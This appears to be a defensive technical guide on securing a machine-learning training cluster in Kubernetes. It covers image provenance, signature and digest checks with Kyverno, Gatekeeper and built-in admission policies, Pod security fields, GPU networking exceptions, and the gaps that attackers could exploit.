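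A lab that requires provenance on every image must handle outside images that have none. It can rebuild them from source on its own builder, which is slow for something as large as a deep learning library. Or a second person can approve a specific digest, and the lab's verifier can sign a summary that records the exception.

### From the running image back to a reviewed commit

If the digest of the running `train` image is exactly the one the verifier checked, the connection from the image to its provenance is strong. Breaking it would take a forged signature or two images with the same digest. The connection from the provenance to the builder is also good at build level 3, as long as the platform's administrators are honest.

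Build provenance may not identify the commit an image was built from. SLSA does not require `resolvedDependencies` to be complete, so provenance can reach build level 3 and still name only a branch. A verifier should refuse an image if its provenance has no commit hash for the expected repository. Kubernetes' release provenance includes a commit hash.

Most labs would have to infer the next link, from the commit to its review. Without a source summary, the verifier sees only that the image came from `main`, and the lab assumes the commit was reviewed because `main` requires review. SLSA advises against inferring security from a system's configuration in this way. An administrator could switch off the review rule, push a change and switch the rule back on ten minutes later. The build provenance would still be accurate, and the commit would still be on `main`. A source summary is supposed to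 catch this, because a lapse in a rule resets the period for which the source host can attest that the rule was enforced. Even then, the source level covers only changes made since the lab adopted the rule. Older code in the same repository may never have been reviewed by a second person, and it goes into every new image.

The reviewed commit also accounts for only part of the image. The rest comes from the base image and packages that the build downloads, and an artifact's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies. A lab can check the provenance of each dependency in turn, but according to SLSA, some exceptions are almost always necessary because every compiler was built with an earlier compiler.

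Checking the dependencies' attestations wouldn't always help either. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used computer vision library. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations, so a check would have passed them. According to Nesbitt, the attackers later uploaded other malicious releases with a stolen token, and a check would have caught those because they had no attestations. A lab that installed one of the first releases during a build could have produced an image that had accurate level 3 provenance and came from a reviewed commit but contained the attackers' code.

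## Which Kubernetes policy tools can enforce these checks?

Provenance doesn't prevent someone from running an image that lacks it, so something in the cluster has to check the evidence and reject Pods that fail. Nirmata's *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno* (2026) gives the example of a stolen credential or a manual push, which can put an untrusted image into production even if the official pipeline meets SLSA build level 3. Nirmata is the company behind Kyverno and benefits from this argument, but the argument is correct.

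Most operators would choose between ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which is part of Kubernetes, and two webhooks, OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno. All three can inspect a job specification. They differ mainly in whether they can contact a registry, which any signature check requires.

### How the three designs work

With ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, an administrator stores a CEL rule in the cluster and the API server evaluates it in its own process, so there is no separate service to run. The feature has been stable since version 1.30 (Kubernetes, 2024). A rule can read the request and some objects already in the cluster, which lets it require a digest or a particular registry. It can't fetch a signature, because it can't make network calls.

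Its counterpart for changing objects, MutatingAdmissionPolicy, became stable in version 1.36 in April (Kubernetes, 2026). It can't contact a registry either, so it can't look up which digest a tag points to.

Gatekeeper is a webhook built on Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. Its rules are written in CEL or in Rego, OPA's own language. To check a signature, a Rego rule calls a function named `external_data`, which sends the image names to a separate server called a provider. Ratify is one such provider, and it can verify both Notation and Cosign signatures, according to the Notary Project. A single check involves the API server, Gatekeeper, Ratify and the registry, and a fault in any of them can hold up a job. According to Gatekeeper's *External Data* documentation, the connection to the provider must also be encrypted, so the lab has more certificates to renew.

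Kyverno is also a webhook, but it fetches and verifies signatures itself. Its older rules all use one object type, ClusterPolicy. Its newer rules use CEL and have a separate type for each task. The type for images, ImageValidatingPolicy, became stable in version 1.17, according to CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno 1.17* (2026). In August, Kyverno (2026) deprecated ClusterPolicy and planned to remove it in version 1.20, estimated for November. Many published examples, including those on Kyverno's own Sigstore page, still use ClusterPolicy, so a lab should translate them before relying on them.

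Familiarity can decide which tool a team uses. *Use of admission policy* (2026) explains that the GOV.UK website's infrastructure team kept Gatekeeper so that its engineers would have fewer languages to remember. The team still allows the built-in policies where it needs speed, or where a mutation depends on who sent the request.

The sender's name is useful on a training cluster because Pod requests carry the Job controller's username instead of the researcher's. A MutatingAdmissionPolicy could write the researcher's name into the Job's Pod template at submission, and a later rule could read it from the Pod. The policy would have to overwrite any name the researcher put there, and another rule would have to stop people from creating Pods directly with a false name.

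### One rule in three forms

Suppose a lab wants every image to come from its own registry and to have a digest in its name. As a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, the rule looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: lab-images-by-digest
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
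      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: images
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.map(c, c.image) +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([]).map(c, c.image) +
      object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([]).map(c, c.image)
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.images.all(i, i.matches(
        '^registry[.]lab[.]example/[^@]+@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$'))
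    message: "Use an image from registry.lab.example, named by digest."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: lab-images-by-digest
spec:
  policyName: lab-images-by-digest
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The policy has no effect until the binding at the end turns it on. The rule covers init containers, which run before the main program, and ephemeral containers, which people add to a running Pod for debugging. Without the slash after the registry's name, the pattern would also accept a longer server name that begins the same way. A complete rule would also check images that a Pod mounts as volumes, a feature that Kubernetes made stable in version 1.36.

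Kyverno's version needs only a different header, because its ValidatingPolicy type has the same structure:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: lab-images-by-digest
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  # failurePolicy, matchConstraints, variables
  # and validations as above
```

Gatekeeper splits the rule into a template, which contains the logic, and a constraint, which applies it to certain objects. In Rego:

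```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: labimages
spec:
  crd:
    spec:
      names:
        kind: LabImages
  targets:
  - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
    rego: |
      package labimages

      fields := ["containers", "initContainers", "ephemeralContainers"]
      images := {c.image | c := input.review.object.spec[fields[_]][_]}

      violation[{"msg": msg}] {
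        img := images[_]
        not regex.match(`^registry[.]lab[.]example/[^@]+@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$`, img)
        msg := sprintf("%v is not a lab image named by digest", [img])
      }
---
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: LabImages
metadata:
  name: lab-images-by-digest
spec:
  enforcementAction: deny
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      kinds: ["Pod"]
```

All three would reject the fine-tuning job because it specifies its image by a tag, `train:stable`, instead of a digest. Researchers don't have to copy digests by hand, since Kyverno's older image rules add them by default and Gatekeeper can get them from a provider. If the provider fails, Gatekeeper returns an error by default. A training cluster should keep that default rather than set Gatekeeper to substitute a fixed value, as the sample in its documentation does with `busybox:latest`, a small general-purpose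 image.

### Adding "and be signed by our build workflow"

Kyverno needs one more policy. In this one, the issuer and subject appear without their web prefixes:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: signed-by-build-workflow
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
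      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  matchImageReferences:
  - glob: "registry.lab.example/*"
  attestors:
  - name: build
    cosign:
      keyless:
        identities:
        - issuer: "token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
          subject: "github.com/example-lab/training-images/
            .github/workflows/build.yml@refs/heads/main"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
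      images.containers.map(i,
        verifyImageSignatures(i, [attestors.build])).all(n, n > 0)
    message: "The build workflow has not signed this image."
```

The expression covers only the main containers, so the lab would repeat it for other container types. `matchImageReferences` selects the images that the policy applies to, according to Nirmata's *Leveling Up Policy Enforcement in Kubernetes* (2025). The lab needs both policies because images from any other registry skip the signature check, and only the registry rule blocks them.

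With Gatekeeper, the lab installs Ratify, gives it the trusted root and the expected signer, and registers its address as a provider. The template then needs these extra lines, here for version 1 of Ratify:

```text
checks := external_data({"provider": "ratify-provider",
                         "keys": [i | i := images[_]]})

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  checks.system_error != ""
  msg := "The signature check did not run."
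}
violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  count(checks.errors) > 0
  msg := sprintf("Signature check errors: %v", [checks.errors])
}
violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  result := checks.responses[_]
  not result[1].isSuccess
  msg := sprintf("%v: signature not accepted", [result[0]])
}
```

The template needs the two blocks about errors because Gatekeeper refuses a Pod only if a violation applies. If the template checked only for bad signatures, Gatekeeper could admit a Pod when Ratify returned an error instead of a result. The expected signer is set in Ratify's configuration, not in the template, so changes to that configuration need the same review as changes to the rule.

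ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't do the check at all, but it can use the result of an earlier one. The lab's own verifier could add the digest of each image it approves to a list stored in the cluster. The policy would then need one parameter and one expression:

```yaml
  paramKind:
    apiVersion: v1
    kind: ConfigMap
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.images.all(i, i.split('@sha256:')[1] in params.data)
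```

The binding names the list and should refuse every Pod if the list is missing. The check doesn't need to contact the registry or the signature service for each job, which helps when thousands of Pods start at once. However, anyone who can edit the list can approve any image. A ConfigMap also holds at most one mebibyte, or roughly 14,000 digests, so a lab that rebuilds images all day would have to prune or split the list.

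Kyverno also checks provenance itself, while Gatekeeper uses a provider. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced the public preview of a provider that checks GitHub's build attestations.

A rule can also check a signed record of code review. An example from Kyverno requires a specific repository, the branch `main`, and Ana or Bob among the reviewers. It doesn't compare the reviewers with the author, so it would accept a change that Bob wrote if the record also listed Bob as the reviewer. A lab that used this example should add that comparison.

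### How the tools compare

| | Gatekeeper with Ratify | Kyverno | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | Yes, through the provider | Yes, built in | No, only a list of digests approved earlier |
| Provenance checks | Yes, through a provider | Yes, built in | No |
| Mutation | Yes, including tag to digest | Yes, including tag to digest | No; MutatingAdmissionPolicy changes fields but can't look up a digest |
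| Checks on running objects | Periodic audit | Periodic scans and reports | None of its own; Gatekeeper's audit can run CEL rules |
| If the engine is down | API server admits or refuses, depending on the webhook's failure policy | Same as Gatekeeper | No separate engine to go down |
| Added latency | Two network calls inside the cluster, plus registry requests if nothing is cached | One network call, plus registry requests if nothing is cached | No network calls |
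| Maturity | Gatekeeper well established; its external data feature is documented as beta | Image policies stable since 1.17 (February 2026) | Stable since Kubernetes 1.30 (2024) |

Ratify is the least settled part of the Gatekeeper design. It has been in the Sandbox, CNCF's entry level for projects, since August 2024. Version 1.4 added checks against lists of revoked certificates, according to CNCF's *Announcing Ratify v1.4.0* (2025). Version 2, a rewrite published as an alpha, replaces the server program and moves the key settings, so anyone who installs version 1 should expect to migrate. Gatekeeper has reached version 3.23.0, according to the release notes in *Update gatekeeper*, an update request in a US Defense Department code repository.

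Kyverno needs regular upgrades. In April, Kyverno (2026) told users to plan for a three-month support window or buy a commercial distribution with longer support. On an isolated cluster, someone has to bring in and test each new version.

A lab can use different tools for different checks. The registry and digest rule belongs in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, where it keeps working during a webhook outage. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes has also had a beta feature that loads such policies from files on the API server's disk. Policies loaded this way apply as soon as the server starts, and they can stop people from changing the admission rules stored in the cluster. Signature checks need a webhook, and Kyverno is probably the better choice for a lab starting from nothing because it has one less service to run. A lab that already uses Gatekeeper can keep it for both kinds of check. Gatekeeper's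 *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* describes how Gatekeeper can generate built-in policies from CEL templates, but rules that use a provider must be written in Rego and stay in Gatekeeper.

Sigstore's policy-controller is a webhook that checks only images. GitHub's instructions are to install the controller, add a trusted root and an image policy, and then turn on the policy in each namespace. This makes it simple to try, but a namespace created later has no check until someone turns it on. Kubewarden runs policies as WebAssembly modules, a portable compiled format. According to SUSE's *Gatekeeper support*, existing Gatekeeper policies should work once compiled. Google's Binary Authorization is a managed service for Google's Kubernetes products. The operator lists trusted signers, and the service blocks image digests that those signers haven't approved.

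### Block's signature checks

Block, a financial technology company, added signature checks to an admission controller it had already built on OPA. The main reasons given in Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* are that a second admission controller would have been another possible point of failure for the whole cluster and that commercial products charged per node.

Block's engineers added a function called `verify()` to Rego. A policy passes it the image names from a Pod. For each image, the function looks up which key should have signed images from that registry, fetches the signature from Amazon's registry and verifies it with Amazon's key management service. An image that matches no entry in the configuration fails, so forgetting to configure a registry blocks its images rather than letting them through unchecked.

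The function also returns details that the build system signed along with the image, such as the repository, commit and branch, and whether that branch is the default. A policy can then refuse an image built from the wrong branch, even if the right system built it. Like SLSA provenance, these details are reliable only if the build's own steps can't use the signing key.

Block applies its rules to Pods rather than to the Jobs and other objects that create them, because each type of object stores image names in a different place. Checking Pods keeps the rules simpler and covers everything that runs. On a training cluster, applying the same rule to Jobs as well would give researchers an immediate error when they submit a Job that breaks it, but enforcement would still depend on the Pod rule.

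The policy removes images that have an exception, and those from approved repositories, before it calls `verify()`, so their signatures are not checked. Someone who can write to an approved repository can therefore run any image from it. A lab could limit each exception to one digest.

If the controller doesn't finish checking a Pod within 10 seconds, the API server refuses the Pod. To stay within this limit, the controller verifies all of a Pod's images in parallel and caches each result for an hour, except for temporary failures such as network timeouts, so that the next attempt can succeed. In system namespaces, the API server admits Pods even if the controller fails, and Block has an alert for this.

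The controller also stores "unsigned" results, so if a researcher submits a job moments before the build system signs the image, the cluster may keep refusing the image for up to an hour. The controller stores each result under the image name as submitted. If that name has only a tag, an approval can remain in effect after the tag starts pointing to a different image, which is another reason to require digests.

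Block gives no measured latency or throughput, but a simple calculation shows why caching is essential for training. Suppose a run starts 2,000 Pods from one image and a full check takes half a second. Without a cache, the webhook does 1,000 seconds of work and sends at least 2,000 requests to the registry. If three copies of the webhook each keep a cache, three full checks could be enough, plus a few for Pods that arrive before the first result is ready. By default, Gatekeeper caches a provider's responses for three minutes, which is long enough for most of such a burst and limits how long a wrong response lasts. The recommended time limit for a Gatekeeper provider's response is one or two seconds, while several of Kyverno's sample policies allow 30.

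### Moving from audit to enforcement

Enforcing these rules for everyone at once would probably stop a lot of legitimate work, so each tool has a mode that records violations without blocking anything. Giant Swarm, which runs Kubernetes clusters for other companies, says that a violation in Kyverno's audit mode produces a report and an event attached to the object. A lab can sort these reports by cause, such as images named by tag, unsigned outside images, and debugging images that a researcher pushed from a laptop. It can then fix the causes that affect the most jobs.

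Next, the lab can warn people without refusing their jobs. A warning about a Pod goes to whatever created the Pod, which is usually the Job controller and not the researcher, so the warning rule has to apply to Jobs. The lab can then start refusing jobs that fail the checks, one namespace at a time, beginning with a team that can tolerate interruptions and moving quickly to the namespaces whose accounts can read model weights.

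Once enforcement begins, Kyverno's reports no longer list blocked objects, because Kubernetes never creates them. The lab has to count refusals from the API server's audit log or the webhook's metrics. Block has an alert for a high refusal rate, which can indicate an attack but will more often mean that someone broke the build system's signing step.

Enforcement can break training runs that started before it was turned on. It doesn't stop Pods that are already running, so a run with unsigned images may continue for weeks. But if a node fails and the Job controller requests a replacement Pod, the API server will refuse it. Administrators can use the audit reports to find long runs that need a signed image before their namespace switches to refusal. The digest rule above can cause trouble even sooner. It covers updates because Kubernetes allows people to change the image of a running Pod, but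 the Job controller also updates each finished Pod to remove a tracking marker. If an old Pod's image is named by tag, the API server would refuse that update and the Job could never complete. Exempting updates that leave the image names unchanged prevents this.

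## What else in a job specification has to be checked?

A container image's signature covers only the image, so the cluster also needs rules for how a job runs it. Suppose the fine-tuning job names its image by digest, and the official build workflow signed that image. A researcher could still add the line `privileged: true` to the job specification, and the image would run with almost complete control of the machine. Changing the service account could give the job access to a different model's weights.

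### What each field can give a job

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three sets of rules. "Privileged" restricts nothing and suits system software. "Baseline" blocks the known ways for a Pod to gain extra privileges but accepts a Pod with default settings. "Restricted" also makes containers run as an ordinary user and give up nearly all special permissions. An administrator applies a standard by labeling a namespace.

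Many of the fields that matter on a training cluster fall outside these standards:

| Field | What it can give the job | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| `privileged` | Root's full powers on the node and all its devices | Baseline forbids it |
| `capabilities` | Individual root powers, such as changing network settings | Baseline lets a Pod add 13 of them, restricted only one |
| `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC` | The node's network, process list or shared memory | Baseline forbids all three |
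| `hostPath` volumes | Files on the node, including system credentials | Baseline forbids them |
| Storage claims | Shared datasets, code and checkpoints | A list of claims for each team |
| `runAsUser` and group settings | Files that belong to that user or group | Restricted forbids only user 0 (root); a lab can assign numbers to each team |
| GPU and network card requests | The devices themselves | A quota for each namespace |
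| `serviceAccountName` | Everything the account can reach | A rule on who may use it, and with which image |
| Secrets | Passwords and tokens for other services | Separate namespaces, or a list of permitted Secrets |
| Labels and annotations | Different firewall rules, extra networks | A list of permitted values |
| `nodeSelector`, `tolerations`, `nodeName` | A place on reserved nodes, next to more sensitive jobs | Fixed values for each namespace |
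| `priorityClassName` | The ability to push other jobs off their nodes | A quota on high-priority classes |

The fine-tuning job meets baseline as written. Under restricted, the cluster would refuse its Pods until the researcher added these lines to the container:

```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
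```

These settings protect the node but not the model weights, because a job that meets the restricted standard can still copy every checkpoint its account can read.

Anyone who can create PersistentVolumes, the cluster's records of available storage, can also get around a ban on `hostPath` volumes. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, they can create a PersistentVolume that points to the node's own file system. A Pod can then mount it through an ordinary storage claim. Only administrators should be able to create PersistentVolumes.

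User and group numbers also have to be checked, because Linux uses them to decide who can open a file. Many network file servers accept these numbers without verifying them, so a researcher who sets `runAsUser` to a colleague's number could read the colleague's files on shared storage. Groups can also come from the image. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), a Pod declares groups 3000 and 4000, but its process also belongs to group 50000 because a file inside the image lists it. Policy engines can't detect this group because it doesn't appear in the specification. Setting `supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict`, a stable feature since version 1.35, makes the container runtime ignore the image's groups. A researcher could still request group 50000 in the specification, but a policy rule can reject that request.

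The simplest way to protect service accounts and Secrets is to give each account that can read valuable weights its own namespace, because the Kubernetes documentation describes boundaries inside a namespace as weak. Researchers also shouldn't be able to edit the namespace's labels, or they could switch it from restricted to privileged.

Operators often reserve nodes with a taint, a mark that keeps Pods away unless they have a matching toleration. But researchers write tolerations in their own job specifications, so the taint separates jobs only if a rule controls who may use the toleration. A Pod that sets `nodeName` skips the scheduler, but a rule can refuse any new Pod that sets this field.

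### Where GPU work needs exceptions

A job that only needs GPUs can meet the restricted standard. It requests `nvidia.com/gpu`, and a system program called a device plugin gives the container access to the right devices. A job needs exceptions when its GPUs exchange data between machines.

Large training runs usually do this with RDMA, in which a network card reads and writes another machine's memory directly. The program has to lock that memory in place. Azure explains that a container can lock only a small amount of memory unless it has the `IPC_LOCK` capability, which removes the limit. The baseline standard doesn't permit `IPC_LOCK`, so an ordinary multi-node training job can fail it. Kubernetes offers no standard between baseline and privileged, on the grounds that such needs vary too much between applications. An operator in a hurry may then label the whole namespace privileged, which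 also permits everything else in the table. It is safer to reproduce the baseline rules in a policy engine and allow `IPC_LOCK` as the only exception.

Vendors' examples differ in the privileges they request. In Mellanox's *Deploy MacVLAN Network with RDMA Shared Device*, a guide to NVIDIA's network cards, the test Pod adds only the `IPC_LOCK` capability. Mellanox's *Deploy SR-IOV Network with RDMA* explains how to split one card into several virtual ones, and its test Pod also sets `privileged: true`. That setting includes every capability, so a lab should try the job without it before copying the example. A drawback of device sharing is that, in Azure's version, any Pod that claims a share can use all of the node's RDMA network cards.

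Some exceptions allow much faster networking. NVIDIA's *GKE TCPXO Networking Prerequisites* covers a fast GPU network on Google's managed Kubernetes service. In a test with 16 GPUs, the network reached about 340 gigabytes per second for large messages, compared with about 4 over ordinary networking. Labs are unlikely to give up that speed to meet baseline. The setup doesn't use privileged mode or the node's network, but it does need the capability `NET_ADMIN` and access to several directories on the node, including one that controls kernel network settings.

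NVIDIA's example gives `NET_ADMIN` and the kernel settings to a small helper container, not to the training container. A lab can write a narrow exception that permits them only in a container whose image has the approved helper's digest. If the rule checked only the container's name, a researcher could use that name for a container running any code. The example also gives the helper access to the GPUs through an annotation, which the Pod Security Standards don't check.

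Training programs load data in several processes, which can run out of the 64 megabytes of shared memory that a container typically gets. Mounting an in-memory scratch volume at `/dev/shm` solves this within the restricted standard, so the job doesn't need an exception for `hostIPC`.

Sharing GPU memory between containers is harder. Patil (2025), in *Kubernetes CUDA IPC*, tested four setups by switching permissions on and off:

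| Setup | Needs `privileged`? | How the containers see each other's processes |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pods, classic device plugin | Yes | `hostPID` |
| Two Pods, Dynamic Resource Allocation | No | `hostPID` |
| One Pod, classic device plugin | Yes | A process list shared within the Pod |
| One Pod, Dynamic Resource Allocation | No | A process list shared within the Pod |

Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer way for Kubernetes to assign devices, lets several containers claim the same GPU. None of the demonstrated setups needed `hostIPC`, because the containers exchanged the memory's address details through a file. The demonstrations were small, with one producer and one consumer, but they are a good reason to question any GPU job that asks for privileged mode. Even the safest setup adds the `IPC_LOCK` capability, so it still fails the Baseline level of Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards.

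Profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, can need extra privileges. By default, NVIDIA's driver lets only administrators read the GPU's performance counters, so a profiler in a container needs the `SYS_ADMIN` capability to read them. According to Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*, a container with this capability can always gain further privileges, regardless of its other settings. Instead of granting the capability, a lab can change the driver setting on a few profiling nodes and keep jobs with valuable weights off those nodes.

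The software that manages these devices also needs broad access. NVIDIA tells administrators to label its Network Operator's namespace as privileged if the cluster enforces the standards. Researchers should not have permission to create Pods or Jobs in that namespace.

### Checking the objects that create Pods

Objects other than Jobs can also lead to Pods. With Kubeflow, an open-source machine learning toolkit, a researcher submits a TrainJob. This creates a JobSet, a group of related Jobs, and those Jobs create the Pods. Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines, has its own object called a RayCluster.

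A rule on Pods, like Block's, also covers any resource type that the lab installs later, but the researcher may not see the refusal. In a Ray guide reproduced by kube-ai, a restricted namespace accepts a RayCluster that lacks the required security settings, and then no Pods appear. Kueue holds jobs in a queue until their team has spare quota. A queued Job has no Pods yet, so the Pod rule doesn't apply until the job leaves the queue, which can delay the refusal by days.

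A rule on the parent object avoids this delay and can check who submitted the job, but objects of any type without a rule are admitted unchecked. Kyverno's *Auto-Gen Rules* explains that Kyverno copies Pod rules to seven built-in types, but administrators have to list custom types themselves. Kyverno doesn't make these copies if the rule selects Pods by name, label or annotation.

Gatekeeper builds a temporary Pod from the parent's template and tests it against the Pod rules. According to Gatekeeper's *Validating Workload Resources using ExpansionTemplate*, the temporary Pod can lack containers that another webhook adds later, and rules about the requesting user don't work on it. In these cases, the real Pod still has to pass the Pod rules.

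Checks on parent objects such as Jobs therefore can't replace the Pod rule, which must apply to every Pod. Kubernetes warns against exempting controllers' accounts from Pod checks, because exempting the Job controller would also exempt anyone who can create a Job.

Exemptions for child objects need similar care. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* requires a queue name on every Job except those that list a JobSet as their owner. This is reasonable for managing queues, but the person who submits a Job can fill in its owner field, so a security rule should also check that the request came from the JobSet controller's account. The same guide recommends refusing jobs that request no resources, because Kueue counts them as using nothing, so their quota doesn't limit them.

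Some platforms use templates to limit what researchers can set. In Kubeflow, administrators write the template and a TrainJob refers to it, but Kubeflow's *PodTemplate Overrides* lists service accounts, tolerations and extra volumes among the settings that a TrainJob can change. The newer feature that replaces these overrides has the same purpose. The template therefore saves work, but further rules are needed to limit what researchers can set.

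NVIDIA's Run:ai platform can set a fixed value for a field, block the field or offer a short list of choices. NVIDIA's *Supported Workload Types Policies* warns that a policy may stop enforcing correctly if someone changes how the platform maps an object's fields. A separate rule that checks Pods would still apply.

### Rules that join an identity to an image

Rules that check one field at a time accept any mixture of approved values. If a lab approves 20 images, 5 service accounts and 10 storage claims, a job can combine one of each in 1,000 ways, although the lab may need only 20 of them. An unneeded combination might run a signed debugging image, which includes a command shell, under the `finetune-runner` service account. Someone with a researcher's stolen token could submit that job and copy the base model without breaking any rule.

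A binding rule instead lists what may run under a particular identity. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes this approach on Borg, its internal cluster system. Each service identity has a policy listing the code and configuration that may use it, and the configuration needs review as well as the code. Borg checks the policy before it issues the job's credentials, even if the person submitting the job has permission to submit it. Development jobs that can't reach sensitive data face fewer controls.

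Google Cloud sells a simpler version for Kubernetes that lets an operator require particular signers for each service account. It checks images but not mounts or commands, and an image on the exempt list can run under any account.

A lab can write a fuller rule in CEL. This part of a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy applies to any Pod that uses `finetune-runner` to read a checkpoint:

```yaml
  matchConditions:
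  - name: uses-finetune-runner
    expression: >-
      request.namespace == 'finetuning' &&
      object.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('') == 'finetune-runner'
  validations:
  - message: "This account may run only the train image and its script."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c,
        c.image.matches(
          '^registry[.]lab[.]example/train(:[^@]+)?@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$') &&
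        c.?command.orValue([]) == ['python', '/app/finetune.py'])
  - message: "This account may not run init or debugging containers."
    expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.initContainers) &&
      !has(object.spec.ephemeralContainers)
  - message: "Use only scratch space and read-only training data."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
        has(v.emptyDir) ||
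        (has(v.projected) &&
          v.projected.sources.all(s, !has(s.secret))) ||
        (has(v.persistentVolumeClaim) &&
          v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName == 'training-data' &&
          v.persistentVolumeClaim.?readOnly.orValue(false)))
```

The rule permits projected volumes because Kubernetes uses one to deliver the Pod's identity token, but it rejects any that contain a Secret. The signature rule still requires the image to come from the `train` repository and have the right signature.

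The debugging image now fails. The original fine-tuning job fails too, because its script is in the shared directory. A command or a writable mount can bring in unsigned code, so the team would have to put the script in the image. A complete rule would also list the permitted environment variables, because a variable can hold a Secret or change which libraries Python loads. It would also refuse start-up hooks and health checks that run commands.

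The lab still has to decide who may use the account. This line belongs in a policy on the creation of Jobs, where the request still carries the researcher's name and groups:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('')
        != 'finetune-runner' ||
      'finetuning-team' in request.userInfo.groups
```

If researchers can also create JobSets or TrainJobs in the namespace, those types need an equivalent check, and the Job rule needs an exception for the controller that creates Jobs from them. It is easier to let researchers create only one type of object in a namespace that has access to weights.

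The lab also has to prevent researchers from getting the account's credentials without running a Pod. According to Kubernetes, anyone with permission to create token requests for existing service accounts can get those accounts' tokens directly. Rules on Pods don't apply to these requests, so the lab has to withhold that permission from researchers for `finetune-runner`.

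## Is the image that was checked the image that runs?

An admission check approves a Pod once, but the node may not fetch the image until hours or days later. If the Pod names its image by tag, the node can download a different image from the one that passed the signature check.

### How a tag can change after the check

Suppose the cluster requires signatures but not digests, and the fine-tuning job asks for `train:stable`:

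| Time | What happens | `stable` points to |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The webhook looks up the tag, finds a valid signature on its digest and approves the Pod. The API server stores the Pod with the name `train:stable`. | `4be1c7...`, signed |
| 09:01 | The Pod starts waiting for eight free GPUs. | `4be1c7...`, signed |
| 11:30 | An attacker with write access to the registry moves the tag. | `e90b52...`, unsigned |
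| 14:00 | A node becomes free and asks the registry for `train:stable`. | `e90b52...`, unsigned |
| 14:05 | The unsigned image runs under `finetune-runner` and can read the base model. | `e90b52...`, unsigned |

The signature check correctly passed `4be1c7...`, but the stored Pod doesn't contain that digest, so the node has no record of which image passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is especially long on a training cluster, where Pods often wait for GPUs.

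The gap also causes problems when there is no attacker. If a colleague publishes a new build at 11:30, a run that starts its Pods at different times can end up with two versions of the training code. A node that already has a `train:stable` image on disk won't contact the registry by default, so it may run a copy older than the one the webhook checked.

### Replacing the tag with a digest

The remedy is for the webhook to write the digest it verified into the Pod before the API server stores it:

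```yaml
image: registry.lab.example/train:stable@sha256:4be1c7...
```

The node now requests `4be1c7...` and can hash what it receives to confirm that it matches. Moving the tag at 11:30 has no effect on this job.

In its older rules, Kyverno does this in two steps, according to Kyverno's *Verify Images*. During mutating admission, it verifies the image and adds the digest. During validating admission, it checks that the image has a digest and that the Pod carries an annotation marking the image as verified. The newer policy type has a setting for each part, described in Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*. A lab could add them to the signature policy for the `train` image:

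```yaml
  validationConfigurations:
    mutateDigest: true   # add the digest to an image named by tag
    verifyDigest: true   # refuse an image without a digest
    required: true       # refuse an image that the policy has not verified
```

Other tools leave more to the operator. Kubewarden's verification functions return the digest they checked, and according to SUSE, the policy then has to make sure that containers start from that digest. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes digester, a separate webhook that adds digests to deployments. A lab that uses a separate tool should run it first and then check the signature on the digest it added, because if both tools look up the tag, the registry can return a different digest to each.

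### Where pinning falls short

Another mutating webhook can still change the image name after the digest is added. Kyverno checks images after applying its other mutation rules, but other vendors' webhooks may run later. It is safest to add digests during mutating admission and verify signatures during validating admission.

A digest can identify an index, which is a short document that lists one image for each processor type. A lab with both Intel and Arm machines may publish `train` this way. The webhook pins the index's digest, and each node picks the image that suits its processor. This is still secure, because the index contains the digest of every image it lists. But if only the index is signed, a tool that looks for a signature under an individual image's digest may find none. Cosign's `--recursive` option signs the index and all its images in one command.

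Pinning only the Pod can also let the image change partway through a long run. If a node fails two months in, the Job controller creates a replacement Pod from the Job's template, which still uses `train:stable`. The webhook then pins whichever image the tag points to that day. To keep one version for the whole run, the lab has to pin the template as well and keep the old image and its signature in the registry. Many registries can be set to delete untagged images, which could remove the old image before a replacement Pod needs to download it.

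Deleting a signature is a poor way to withdraw an image. It doesn't stop running Pods, and Kyverno caches successful checks for 60 minutes by default, so new Pods can still pass for up to an hour. A lab that needs to block the image sooner can add a policy rule against its digest, because changing the policy ends the cached approval early.

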